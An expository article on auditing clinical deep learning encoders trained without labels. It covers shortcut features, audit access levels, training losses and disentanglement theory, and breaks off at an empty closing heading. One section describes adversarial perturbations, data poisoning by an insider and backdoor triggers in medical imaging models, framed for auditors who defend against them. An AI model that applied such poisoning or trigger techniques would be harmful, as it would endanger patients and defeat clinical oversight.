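# Auditing and manipulation of clinical deep learning models trained without labels

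## What a clinical model trained without labels is, and what an audit must establish

Most neural networks in medicine were trained on labeled examples, such as chest X-rays on which a radiologist had marked the disease or tissue slides with a confirmed diagnosis. Labeling takes expert time, so many newer clinical systems are first trained on a large collection of raw scans, slides, notes or records without diagnoses, then adapted to a medical task with a small labeled set. An audit of such a system is a structured examination, often by someone outside the team that built it, of whether it works for the reasons and under the conditions its users assume. Much of what the auditor has to examine developed during the first stage of training, before anyone had decided what the system was for.

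### An encoder and a small classifier

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. It downloads RAD-DINO, the network that Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024). RAD-DINO is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each X-ray's embedding has 768 numbers, none of which has an agreed meaning by itself. The information is in the representation, the whole arrangement of embeddings, in which X-rays that the encoder treats as similar are close together.

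RAD-DINO acquired this arrangement through self-supervised learning, or training on a task made from the data itself. In one such task, the network receives a film with patches hidden and predicts a description of the missing parts. According to Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO*, the public version was trained on 882,775 films from five collections in three countries. A large model like this, trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, is called a foundation model.

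The hospital now adds a downstream model, a model for one clinical task built on the embeddings. It can be tiny. If $z$ is the embedding, the probability of pneumothorax is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where $w$ holds 768 weights, $b$ is one offset and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Only these 769 numbers have to come from labelled films. Pérez-García and colleagues trained classifiers of this sort on 1,500 labelled films from the VinDr-CXR collection and tested them on 3,000 more; the hospital will use 1,500 films of its own. It could also change the encoder by fine-tuning, that is, by training the network further on data for its own task, but Microsoft advises that this is typically unnecessary. The same card restricts RAD-DINO to research and rules out clinical practice, so a hospital that really did all this would have its first audit finding before any test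 had run.

### Three meanings of "without labels"

In the strictest sense, a model trained without labels is one whose training uses nobody's reading of the images. RAD-DINO meets this definition, and so does the encoder that Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *RadJEPA*, trained on 839,364 chest X-rays. Labels can still affect which version of such a model is released. Microsoft trained RAD-DINO for 100,000 steps but released the checkpoint from step 35,000 because it performed best on labelled validation images.

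In a looser sense, models that learn by matching images with text are also trained without labels. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web images, and BiomedCLIP, CheXzero and BioViL-T apply the same method to medical images and their captions or reports. No one assigned these images category labels such as "pneumothorax", but a radiology report contains a specialist's written diagnosis. The literature calls several of these models unsupervised. For example, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for both CLIP and its medical relative PubMedCLIP.

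The difference matters to an auditor because text changes what information an encoder keeps. Pérez-García and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on embeddings to check whether they contain given information. Radiology reports seldom mention the patient's sex. A probe predicted sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for BiomedCLIP and 75.1% for BioViL-T.

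The third sense describes a pipeline in which the encoder is trained without labels and the downstream model is trained with a few. The hospital's system is of this type, and its downstream model can suffer when labels are scarce. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) trained new linear classifiers on four frozen encoders, using all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labels on 78,468 chest X-rays. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a diseased film ranks above a healthy one (0.5 is guessing). With a hundredth of the labels, about 785 films, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for I-JEPA, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, and from 0.67 to 0.55 for the chest encoder X-WIN.

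### The questions

Auditors learn more by asking narrow questions than by asking "Is this model safe?", which has no corresponding test. Five narrow questions cover most of what an audit must establish.

- Where did the data and the weights come from? For RAD-DINO this already takes some work: the model card counts 882,775 training films, while *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) gives about 834,000 for the public version.
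- What does the model encode? The worry is a shortcut, also called a Clever Hans effect: a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data for a medically irrelevant reason. One common source is the medical-centre signature, the traces of a hospital's staining, scanner or procedures that a model can read from its images. *Toward universal representations of the living* recommends freezing the encoder and training classifiers to predict hospital, device or protocol from the embeddings.
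- Why did it give this output? One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features, which people can then try to name.
- Do its categories recur? A latent category is a group of patients or samples that the model or a clustering method finds without being given the groups. If the hospital's pneumothorax patients fall into four clusters, the auditor wants to know whether another hospital's patients do too.
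- How does it behave when someone is trying to make it fail?

### What each level of access allows

The access a developer gives an auditor determines how many of these questions the auditor can answer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort access into levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. These levels apply to the hospital's system as follows.

| The auditor has | Level | Possible tests | Still out of reach |
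|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Black-box | Compare scores across patient groups; alter films and watch the score | What the encoder stores; most hidden triggers |
| Embeddings as well | Grey-box | Linear probes, clustering, nearest neighbours, sparse autoencoders | Exact tracing of a score back to pixels |
| Weights as well | White-box | Attacks that follow the model's gradients, pixel-level explanations, trial fine-tuning | Which training films caused a behaviour |
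| Training data and records | Outside-the-box | Search for altered, duplicated or mislabelled films; check how the developer chose the model | Behaviour of the finished model, unless the auditor has that too |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that output-only testing lets the auditor choose inputs that no dataset yet contains and see how the whole system behaves. But Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the auditor tests whatever comes to mind. A failure designed to escape ordinary test sets will probably escape these tests too.

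The access level a paper claims for an attack also needs checking. Mansur and colleagues describe two attacks as black-box, but one of them, SPSA, measures how far each small change to the input moves the embedding, which requires grey-box access on the scale above. An outsider who saw only the hospital's final probability could not run it in that form.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to leading AI systems is often limited to queries and remains at the developer's discretion. Published medical encoders are easier to access. Anyone can download RAD-DINO's weights and the list of its training files, for example. Products built on these encoders may be harder to access. The report-writing system MAIRA-X uses a version of RAD-DINO that its developers trained further on another collection, so an auditor who examined only the public weights would be studying an earlier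 version of the encoder in use.

### Why a flaw in the encoder matters more

A bad classifier harms one task, but an encoder can pass its defects on to every model built on it. Let $f$ be a frozen encoder and $g$ any downstream model. If two films get the same embedding, $f(x) = f(x')$, then $g(f(x)) = g(f(x'))$ for every $g$. So if the encoder discards a distinction that a task needs, no downstream model can recover it from the embedding, however many labelled films it is trained on. If the embedding contains surplus information, such as which hospital took the film, each downstream model may use it or ignore it, depending on the labelled data.

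Microsoft lists classification, segmentation, clustering, image retrieval and report writing as uses for RAD-DINO, so one defect has many places to surface.

Kauffmann and colleagues, for example, merged 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none with COVID-19, with 535 from a public COVID-19 collection, and trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP embeddings. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH film correctly, but wrongly flagged 40% of the disease-free films in the COVID-19 collection. The researchers found that the encoder treated pairs of COVID-positive films as similar because of lettering printed on both. The 40% doesn't by itself show a flaw in the encoder, though, because all the positive cases came from one collection, and any encoder that can tell the collections apart would invite the same mistake. Their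 experiment with CLIP and photographs of trucks isolates the effect better. Pasting a logo onto every image there cut accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Retraining part of a model can repair some of the damage from an attack. In tests by Mansur and colleagues, an attack limited to 80 queries per image lowered I-JEPA's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.53. Retraining only the layers on top of I-JEPA, using both clean and damaged films, raised it to 0.70. Some of that gain probably came from correcting a poor starting point, because a plain linear classifier on the same embeddings had reached 0.75 on clean films.

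### Accident, altered input, poisoned training data

The same small mark on an X-ray film can cause a model to go wrong in three different ways, the first of which is an accidental shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from two makers of scanner. Films from one maker carry a letter "R" in the corner. In the paper's training split, 29 of the 34,683 films from that maker show pneumothorax, against 219 of 34,439 from the other. A model could therefore learn that "R" means a healthy lung.

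Once the model is in use, someone could alter an input, for example by adding an "R" to a diseased film to suppress the flag. A subtler alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to affect how the model handles the input and often too faint for a radiologist to notice. Testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If 30 of 100 attacked diseased films lose their flag, the rate is 30%.

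The model could also be the target of data poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, the attack is a backdoor. In the hospital's pipeline, an insider could poison either the 882,775 unlabelled films or the 1,500 labelled ones.

Each case calls for different evidence. Splitting the test results by scanner exposes the accident. Testers find harmful changes to inputs only if they search for them around individual films. A backdoored model can pass both checks because it behaves normally until it receives the trigger. Researchers have also given the cases uneven attention. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorted 274 studies under eight headings. The most common heading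 was unintended changes to inputs. Deliberate attacks on inputs also had a heading, but deliberate poisoning of training data did not.

For pneumothorax, the best-documented accidental cue is the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Their own probes on MedCLIP, an image-and-text encoder, showed a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But software had assigned the drain labels for healthy patients, and three of the five X-rays they inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled as having none, so the true gap could well be different.

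RAD-DINO deserves suspicion here because its embeddings make chest tubes easy to detect. On the CANDID-PTX dataset, linear classifiers on those embeddings scored 90.8 out of 100 for finding chest tubes, on a measure suited to rare findings, while the next best encoder scored 58.2. This is useful if the task is finding tubes, but it also means that any pneumothorax classifier built on the embeddings could easily use the tube as a cue.

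### Writing the tests down first

An audit must establish which of the many possible tests a hospital's system has to pass. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness test for 31.4%. They found that 33.3% had been shown to perform similarly on several datasets, which proves little when nobody knows how the datasets differ. They propose a robustness specification, a written list of the conditions under which performance on one clinical task must hold. Each entry names a way inputs can degrade and the measure of performance to protect. Their example for a system that reports on MRI scans includes four scanner vendors, common imaging artefacts, and refusal when the image is not an MRI.

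Adapted to the hospital's pneumothorax flag, it might contain these entries.

| Condition | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No chest drain visible | Report sensitivity for these patients separately; a person checks the drain labels | The flag is most useful before treatment |
| Each scanner in the hospital | Same minimum performance, with a stated minimum number of diseased films | The PadChest test split of Pedersen and colleagues had 4 pneumothorax cases from one maker |
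| Over- and underexposed films | Performance holds across the range the machines really produce | Strong brightening cut RadJEPA's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.53 in the tests by Mansur and colleagues |
| Letters and markers | Adding or removing them moves the score by less than a fixed margin | Encoders can read lettering |
| Sex and age groups | No group falls below the minimum | The embedding reveals sex almost perfectly |
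| Wrong body part or view | The system refuses | Pedersen and colleagues found a skull in PadChest, annotated with lung diseases |
| Deliberate alteration | Attack success rate stays below a limit, for a stated size of change and number of queries | Attackers may have query access |

Writing such a list already exposes design faults. A linear layer returns a probability for a skull image just as it does for a chest image, so to meet the refusal entry the hospital must put a separate check in front of the encoder. The exposure entry shows why the choice of test conditions matters. The RadJEPA encoder lost 0.10 when images were brightened but nothing under heavy random noise, so a developer who tested only noise would have called it robust.

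The proposal is an argument that no trial has tested yet. Its example specifications name conditions without pass marks, which the hospital would have to set with its clinicians before anyone sees results. A more serious difficulty is that Xian and colleagues want testers to concentrate on commonly anticipated problems. This is sensible for scanners and exposure, but a backdoor's trigger is designed so that nobody anticipates it. They include poisoning and backdoors among the threats, but for these the hospital can only use the specification to require evidence about where the films and weights came from and who could change them.

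## How the network learns its features, and why they have no built-in meaning

To train an encoder such as RAD-DINO, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower a single score, called the loss. The encoder learns to store whatever helps lower it, so an auditor who knows the loss formula can often guess what surplus information the embeddings will hold. Most medical encoders use one of a handful of formulas.

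### Reconstruction, and the case of Deep Patient

The oldest of these formulas measures how well a network can rebuild its own input. An autoencoder pairs an encoder $f$ with a decoder $g$, a second network that tries to restore the input $x$ from the shorter embedding. Training lowers the average over all inputs of

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \ell\big(x,\; g(f(\tilde{x}))\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch and $\tilde{x}$ is either the input itself or a damaged copy. With damaged copies the network is a denoising autoencoder. It can fill a gap only by using what usually occurs together, as when a prescription for insulin points to a missing diabetes code.

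*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to hospital records at Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers reduced each patient's history up to the end of 2013 to a list that counted how often each diagnosis, medication, procedure and laboratory test appeared. Another unsupervised method found 300 topics in the free-text notes, and the list also included the proportion of each topic in the patient's notes. After the researchers dropped very common and very rare items, each of about 700,000 patients had a list of 41,072 entries, almost all of them zero.

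The network was a stack of three denoising autoencoders with 500 hidden units each. The bottom one learned to restore each patient's list of data after a random share of the entries had been set to zero, and each of the others did the same with the 500 outputs of the layer below. The top layer's 500 outputs formed the patient's embedding. The lists contained past diagnoses, so doctors' judgements were part of the input, but the network was not trained to predict any particular disease.

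To test the embeddings, the team used data from 200,000 other patients to train a random forest for each of 78 diseases. A random forest is a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forests then predicted which diseases another 76,214 patients would be newly diagnosed with in 2014.

| Input to the forests | AUROC | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record entries | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.084 |
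| Gaussian mixture (a clustering method) | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.072 |
| Principal components | 0.696 | 0.879 | 0.104 |
| Deep Patient | 0.773 | 0.929 | 0.181 |

A later review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, credited Deep Patient with over 90% accuracy. The figure is correct but nearly useless as a measure of performance, because most patients don't develop most diseases, so a classifier that rarely raises an alarm will usually be right. For example, the Gaussian mixture ranked patients worse than the raw records did, yet its accuracy was almost nine points higher. Deep Patient did improve on the raw records, but its F-score was only 0.181 out of a possible 1. The F-score is high only if most alarms are right and most cases raise one.

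Some of the failures were easy to trace without examining the network's internals. Hypertension and uncomplicated diabetes stayed below an AUROC of 0.60 whatever the input. The lists recorded how often a patient had a laboratory test but not the result. Because routine check-ups include the tests for both diseases, the counts couldn't separate the sick from the healthy.

The successes were harder to explain. For schizophrenia, the AUROC was 0.853, compared with 0.791 from raw records. Explaining the improvement would have meant tracing 100 decision trees back to thresholds on some of the 500 features. Each feature is a curve applied to a weighted sum of 500 others, which are calculated the same way from another 500, which depend on thousands of record entries. Miotto and colleagues called such features "not easily interpretable" and suggested adding a tool to help clinicians see what drove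 a prediction.

Brandt reports in *Deep Learning* that Joel Dudley, the paper's senior author, admitted the team could build such models without knowing how they work. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield objected to opaque systems in general because their makers could not explain a serious accident. The article listed a wrong diagnosis by a system like Deep Patient among the dangers. Dudley replied that "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes" and that clinical trials could show whether the models were safe.

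The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug does not change after its trial, whereas Miotto and colleagues envisaged a model that the hospital would update constantly as its patients changed. A trial would therefore have tested an earlier version than the one in use. Their own evidence was a retrospective test on records from the same hospital system.

### Predicting the next event

Deep Patient's counts discarded the order of events. The record models of 2025 and 2026 keep it. They write a patient's history as a sequence of coded events $e_1, e_2, \dots$ and learn to predict each one from those before it, by lowering

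$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_t \log p(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}).$$

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, the largest published example, which was trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. Its biggest version has a billion parameters. Comet predicts risk without a separate classifier, by simulating a patient's future many times. In each simulation, it generates a plausible next event, adds it to the record and repeats. If 6 of 60 simulated futures contain a stroke, the predicted risk is 10%. For readmission to hospital within 30 days, Comet's AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best model trained specifically for that task. For patients treated for high blood lipids, purpose-built models did better on every diagnosis, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why.

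Counting simulated futures also makes the risk estimates coarse. With 60 futures, the smallest nonzero risk Comet can report is 1.7%. In the tests of first-time disease, fewer than 1.5% of patients developed any given condition. A patient whose true risk is 1% would get an estimate of zero more than half the time, and so would tie with patients at almost no risk. That may be why Comet beat the purpose-built models' AUROC on only one of those six diseases. Waxler and colleagues also suspect they ran too few simulations.

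Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, also predicts when the next event will come. It gives every possible event $i$ a rate $\lambda_i$, and the rates add up to $\Lambda$. The chance that event $j$ comes next is $\lambda_j/\Lambda$, and the waiting time $T$ has density $\Lambda e^{-\Lambda T}$. Adding the two negative logarithms gives

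$$L = -\log\frac{\lambda_j}{\Lambda} - \log\big(\Lambda e^{-\Lambda T}\big) = -\log \lambda_j + \Lambda T.$$

Suppose only two events are possible, hypertension at a rate of 0.3 per year and diabetes at 0.1. The model predicts an average wait of 2.5 years for the next event, with a one in four chance that it is diabetes. If diabetes arrives after two years, the loss is $2.30 + 0.80 = 3.10$. Raising the diabetes rate to 0.2 would have lowered the loss to 2.61. The term $\Lambda T$ keeps the model from raising every rate, because high rates increase the loss for patients who have no events.

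Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort. Its AUROC averaged about 0.76 across diagnoses in other participants. In a stricter test that left a year between the last input and the outcome, it averaged 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 in Danish registries, without retraining. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c.

These models take named events as input, so a tester can measure how much each past event changed a prediction, even though the layers between input and output are as opaque as Deep Patient's. Shmatko and colleagues did this with SHAP values, which estimate an event's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it across many partial versions of the history. For one participant, a series of digestive diagnoses had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. The researchers warn against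 treating these associations as causal.

Their analysis also showed that the model's predictions depend partly on how the data were collected. UK Biobank combines several sources, and not every participant has hospital records attached. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and Delphi-2M predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Part of this difference is medical, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, and part reflects whose records are complete. Learning either pattern lowers the model's loss. Comet's early warnings are similarly ambiguous. It flagged many patients weeks before their diagnosis, but the analysis could not determine whether it had predicted the diagnosis or picked up traces of tests ordered by a doctor who already suspected it.

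A model can also lower its loss by copying the past, because a patient with a condition such as diabetes receives the same code at visit after visit. Miotto and colleagues ignored repeat diagnoses when they tested their model. RAVEN, the model in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), was trained on NYU Langone Health records to predict everything that will happen at the next visit, with less weight during training on events that the patient has had before.

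Newer models' sequences include the laboratory results that Deep Patient left out, but these results remain hard to predict. In *Scaling laws for autoregressive foundation models on observational health event streams*, Fridgeirsson and Rijnbeek trained models on the timelines of 2.9 million patients and found a loss of 2.19 for clinical codes and 3.87 for numeric values. If those losses use natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty was about equal to that of a choice among 9 equally likely codes or 48 equally likely values. Comet sorts results into bins, which hides small changes.

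### Learning by comparison

For images, many encoders learn by comparison instead of prediction. Contrastive learning starts by making two altered copies, or views, of each film, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the brightness. The encoder has to give the two views similar embeddings while keeping them apart from the other films in the batch, the small group of images that training processes together. If $s_+$ is the similarity of the matching pair and $s_k$ the similarity to each other film, the loss is

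$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}.$$

Similarity is the dot product of two embeddings scaled to length 1, so it runs from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar non-matching images dominate the sum. Google trained REMEDIS, its 2023 family of encoders for X-rays, pathology slides and other medical images, with SimCLR, a method of this kind.

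Take a temperature of 0.5, a matching pair at similarity 0.9 and two other films at 0.1 and 0.0. Dividing by the temperature and exponentiating gives 6.05 for the match and 1.22 and 1.00 for the others, so

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{6.05}{6.05 + 1.22 + 1.00} \approx 0.31.$$

Suppose the film at 0.1 comes from the same hospital as the matching pair, and the encoder responds to the look of that hospital's films, so the similarity rises to 0.7. The film's term in the denominator grows from 1.22 to 4.06, so the hospital's look raises the loss in this batch, to about 0.61. Training then pushes the film away from the one it is compared with. The strength of the push, which is the film's share of the denominator divided by the temperature, rises from 0.30 to 0.73.

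In other batches, encoding the hospital's look helps. An encoder that doesn't encode it might give the matching pair a similarity of only 0.6. Once it starts to, the similarity of any two films from the same hospital rises by 0.3.

| Encoder and batch | Matching pair | Other films | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hospital | 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 0.51 |
| Registers it; other films come from elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 0.31 |
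| Registers it; all films come from one hospital | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.51 |

When the other films come from elsewhere, training strengthens the features that encode the hospital's look, because the two views share that look and the other films lack it. When every film comes from one hospital, the look adds the same amount to every similarity and leaves the loss unchanged. Encoding it then also leaves less room in a fixed-length embedding for whatever distinguishes one patient from another.

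So training rewards the encoder for storing medical-centre signatures when a developer shuffles films from fifty hospitals into small batches, but not when each batch comes from a single hospital. A single hospital may still have several scanners, in which case training rewards the encoder for storing scanner signatures instead. The loss also depends on how similar the films are, regardless of the reason. If the film at 0.7 resembled the pair because both patients had a pneumothorax, the loss would still be 0.61 and training would push them apart just as hard. An auditor with access to the training code should check how it assembled the batches, but only a measurement on the finished encoder can show what it stored.

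### Captions, teachers and hidden patches

Image-text matching uses the same formula with a caption or report in place of the second view. The loss is the average of two contrastive terms, one for finding each image's text in the batch and one for finding each text's image:

$$L_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} + L_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\big).$$

PubMedCLIP was trained this way, as was CONCH, an encoder for pathology slides that was also trained to write captions. Here too, what the network learns depends on the batch. If a batch mixes hospitals that each write reports in their own style, the network can narrow down which report matches an image by recognising the hospital.

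Self-distillation needs no rival films. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, look at different views of one image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Each network turns its view into a list of proportions that add up to 1, $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student, and training lowers

$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k.$$

This loss trains only the student. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, $\theta_T \leftarrow m\,\theta_T + (1-m)\,\theta_S$, with $m$ close to 1. The two networks could agree trivially by giving the same output for every image. Developers prevent this by balancing the teacher's outputs across images, for example by subtracting their running average, and by sharpening each output so that its values can't all be equal. RAD-DINO and the pathology encoders UNI and Virchow2 learned partly in this way.

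Masked prediction hides part of the input and scores the network on the hidden part only. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches and $t_i$ the target for patch $i$,

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i \in M} \big\lVert \hat{t}_i - t_i \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{t}_i$ is the network's prediction from the visible patches. The choice of target makes a large difference. RETFound, an encoder for retinal images, predicts the missing pixels, which makes it a descendant of Deep Patient's fill-in-the-blank task. To get pixels right a network has to spend effort on brightness and texture, including the scanner's own. RadJEPA, the chest X-ray encoder from the previous section, predicts an embedding of the hidden region instead. It can ignore detail that nobody could predict, such as random noise, but a scanner's characteristic look is highly predictable from the rest of the film, so this objective offers no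 protection against it. In RAD-DINO the target is the teacher's description of each hidden patch.

### What crops, colour changes and captions preserve

An encoder trained with any loss that compares two views tends to keep what the views share and lose what differs between them. The developer decides what the views share by choosing how to alter the images.

Training an encoder to match crops of the same image favours large objects near the centre, because most crops contain them. Kauffmann and colleagues examined SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained this way on everyday photographs, and found that in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish and hardly to the fish themselves. A person in the centre is enough to match two crops of the same picture. Classifiers using these embeddings distinguished 16 kinds of fish with 82.2% and 83.1% accuracy. On the photographs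 that contained people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell to 78.6% and 75.6%. Those photographs may be harder to classify, although a supervised network's accuracy generally varied less across such subsets.

Like the fish, a small pneumothorax at the top of the lung may appear in one crop and not the other. The two embeddings are then easiest to match if neither encodes it. No experiment here has measured this effect on chest films, so it is only a reason to test small findings separately.

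Pathologists stain tissue with two dyes, and the resulting pinks and purples vary between laboratories. The usual remedy is to vary the colours of the training images. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) made two randomly recoloured versions of each slide image and penalised their network when the two got different embeddings. This discourages the network from using colour to recognise the image. Their classifier also learned from diagnoses, but the penalty doesn't use them. Their method, trained on frozen embeddings from a pathology foundation model, raised the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.934 on slides recoloured to imitate unfamiliar laboratories.

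Every method Hua and Zhou tried fell to chance accuracy on 150 patients from other institutions. They attribute this to the new slides showing tissue at a different magnification, which recolouring cannot imitate. The simulated laboratories differed only in colour, so success on them could not have revealed the problem. An encoder that learned to ignore colour would also work poorly on stains that turn cells brown in proportion to a protein the pathologist wants to measure.

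Training on captions favors features the writer mentions, which is why report-trained encoders carry a weaker trace of the patient's sex. But it can also favor features the writer never considered findings. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's attention to lettering and faces to how well these identify the right caption. Given the same pair of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. Two encoders can therefore have different shortcuts on the same test images, so an auditor can't assume that findings about one apply to the other.

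### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

So far this has been about what information an embedding holds. Where it sits among the 768 numbers is another matter, and here the mathematics is short. The contrastive loss uses embeddings only through dot products. Let $R$ be a rotation, that is, a matrix with $R^\top R = I$ (strictly this allows mirror images too), and apply it to every embedding. Then

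$$(Rz_i)\cdot(Rz_j) = z_i^\top R^\top R\, z_j = z_i \cdot z_j.$$

Every similarity is unchanged, so the loss is unchanged, and training has no reason to prefer one version over the other.

In a two-dimensional example, one film has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and another has $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the first coordinate happens to track disease and the second tracks the scanner. The dot product of the two embeddings is 0.6. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.14, 0.99)$. Their dot product is still 0.6, but each coordinate now mixes disease and scanner. With 768 dimensions there are infinitely many such rotations, and hardly any of them leave a recognisable property alone on one axis.

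The same holds for most of the other objectives, provided that a plain linear layer follows the embedding. If that layer multiplies by $W$, then $Wz = (WR^\top)(Rz)$, so rotating the embedding and changing the layer's weights to $WR^\top$ leaves the outputs unchanged. A linear probe also gives the same output if its weights are rotated with the embedding, because $w \cdot z = (Rw)\cdot(Rz)$. This is why auditors look for directions in the embedding and not for single numbers. A claim that "feature 212 detects pneumothorax" would need its own evidence, and a second training run of the same encoder could well have no such feature at position 212.

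This argument applies only to the loss, and other parts of training do treat individual coordinates as special. Many networks set negative values to zero one coordinate at a time, and the popular training algorithm Adam adjusts its step separately for each weight. Coordinates can therefore line up with something recognisable, but they don't have to, and the loss doesn't show whether they did. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more readable directions after training.

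Rotating the embeddings does not change the distances between them, and these distances can be informative. Delphi-2M gives each disease its own list of 120 numbers and computes the disease's rate from the dot product of that list with a summary of the patient's history. Shmatko and colleagues found that diseases from the same chapter of the International Classification of Diseases lie close together, although the model never received the chapters. Some of the finer structure, however, follows the source of the records, so diseases do not always lie close together for a medical reason.

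### Can training separate the factors by itself?

In a disentangled representation, changing one underlying factor changes one coordinate, so disease might lie on one axis and the scanner on another. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method, whatever its training objective, can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone.

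Their theorem takes two or more independent factors $z$ that generate the data. It shows that infinitely many one-to-one remappings $f$ exist for which each new factor depends on every old one, while $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. Take disease extent $a$ and stain darkness $b$, both following independent standard bell curves, and define

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

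The new factors also follow independent standard bell curves. We can describe the slides as produced from $a$ and $b$, or as produced from $a'$ and $b'$ by a process that first undoes the mixing. Both descriptions yield the same slides in the same proportions. A method given only the slides must return the same answer in both cases, so if it separates the factors under one description, it must mix them under the other. For bell curves, this is the earlier rotation argument applied to the causes of the data. The theorem also covers distributions that are not symmetric under rotation, such as uniform ones.

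The proof assumes that the factors are independent. Disease and hospital rarely are, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. The proof also assumes that the method uses only single observations. Its result is about arbitrary data, so a particular kind of data may still have structure that singles out one description.

To see whether existing methods benefit from such structure, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of simple images whose true factors were known. They ran each combination of method, setting and collection from 50 random starting points. The starting point and settings affected how well a model separated the factors more than the method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the models that did this well without using the true factors. They also did not find that better-separated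 representations let later classifiers learn from fewer labels. The images showed simple subjects such as coloured shapes and toy cars, and each model had ten coordinates, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about a modern encoder for slides. The selection problem would still apply, so a developer who claims to have separated disease from stain needs labels for both to show it.

Replies to the theorem mostly dispute its premise that no further information about the data or the model is available. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concedes that the theorem leaves out the structure of real data, and that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. Research on identifiability, which studies when data determine their hidden causes, had long before shown that an algorithm can recover the factors, apart from their order and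 scale, if they are independent, do not follow bell curves and mix only by weighted sums. Locatello and colleagues credit this result to Comon's 1994 work and note that recovery generally fails when the mixing is nonlinear, as it is when tissue and dye turn into pixels.

Pairs of observations help more. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) that contrastive training can recover the true factors up to a rotation. The proof relies on two strict conditions, that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that matching pairs differ in a way that fits the loss. Even then, the individual coordinates remain mixed, as the rotation argument implies.

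*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives a result that is more useful to an auditor. It divides the factors into those that stay the same between two views and those that can change, and shows that under suitable conditions training recovers the unchanging group as a block, without the changing ones. Training doesn't separate the factors within the block, but the result holds even when the two groups are correlated, as disease and hospital usually are. The factors the encoder discards therefore depend on how the paired views actually differ. Recolouring a slide by computer changes its colour but leaves the scanner's sharpness and magnification in the block. Scanning the same slide on two machines varies those as well.

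## Tracing the training data and the model weights

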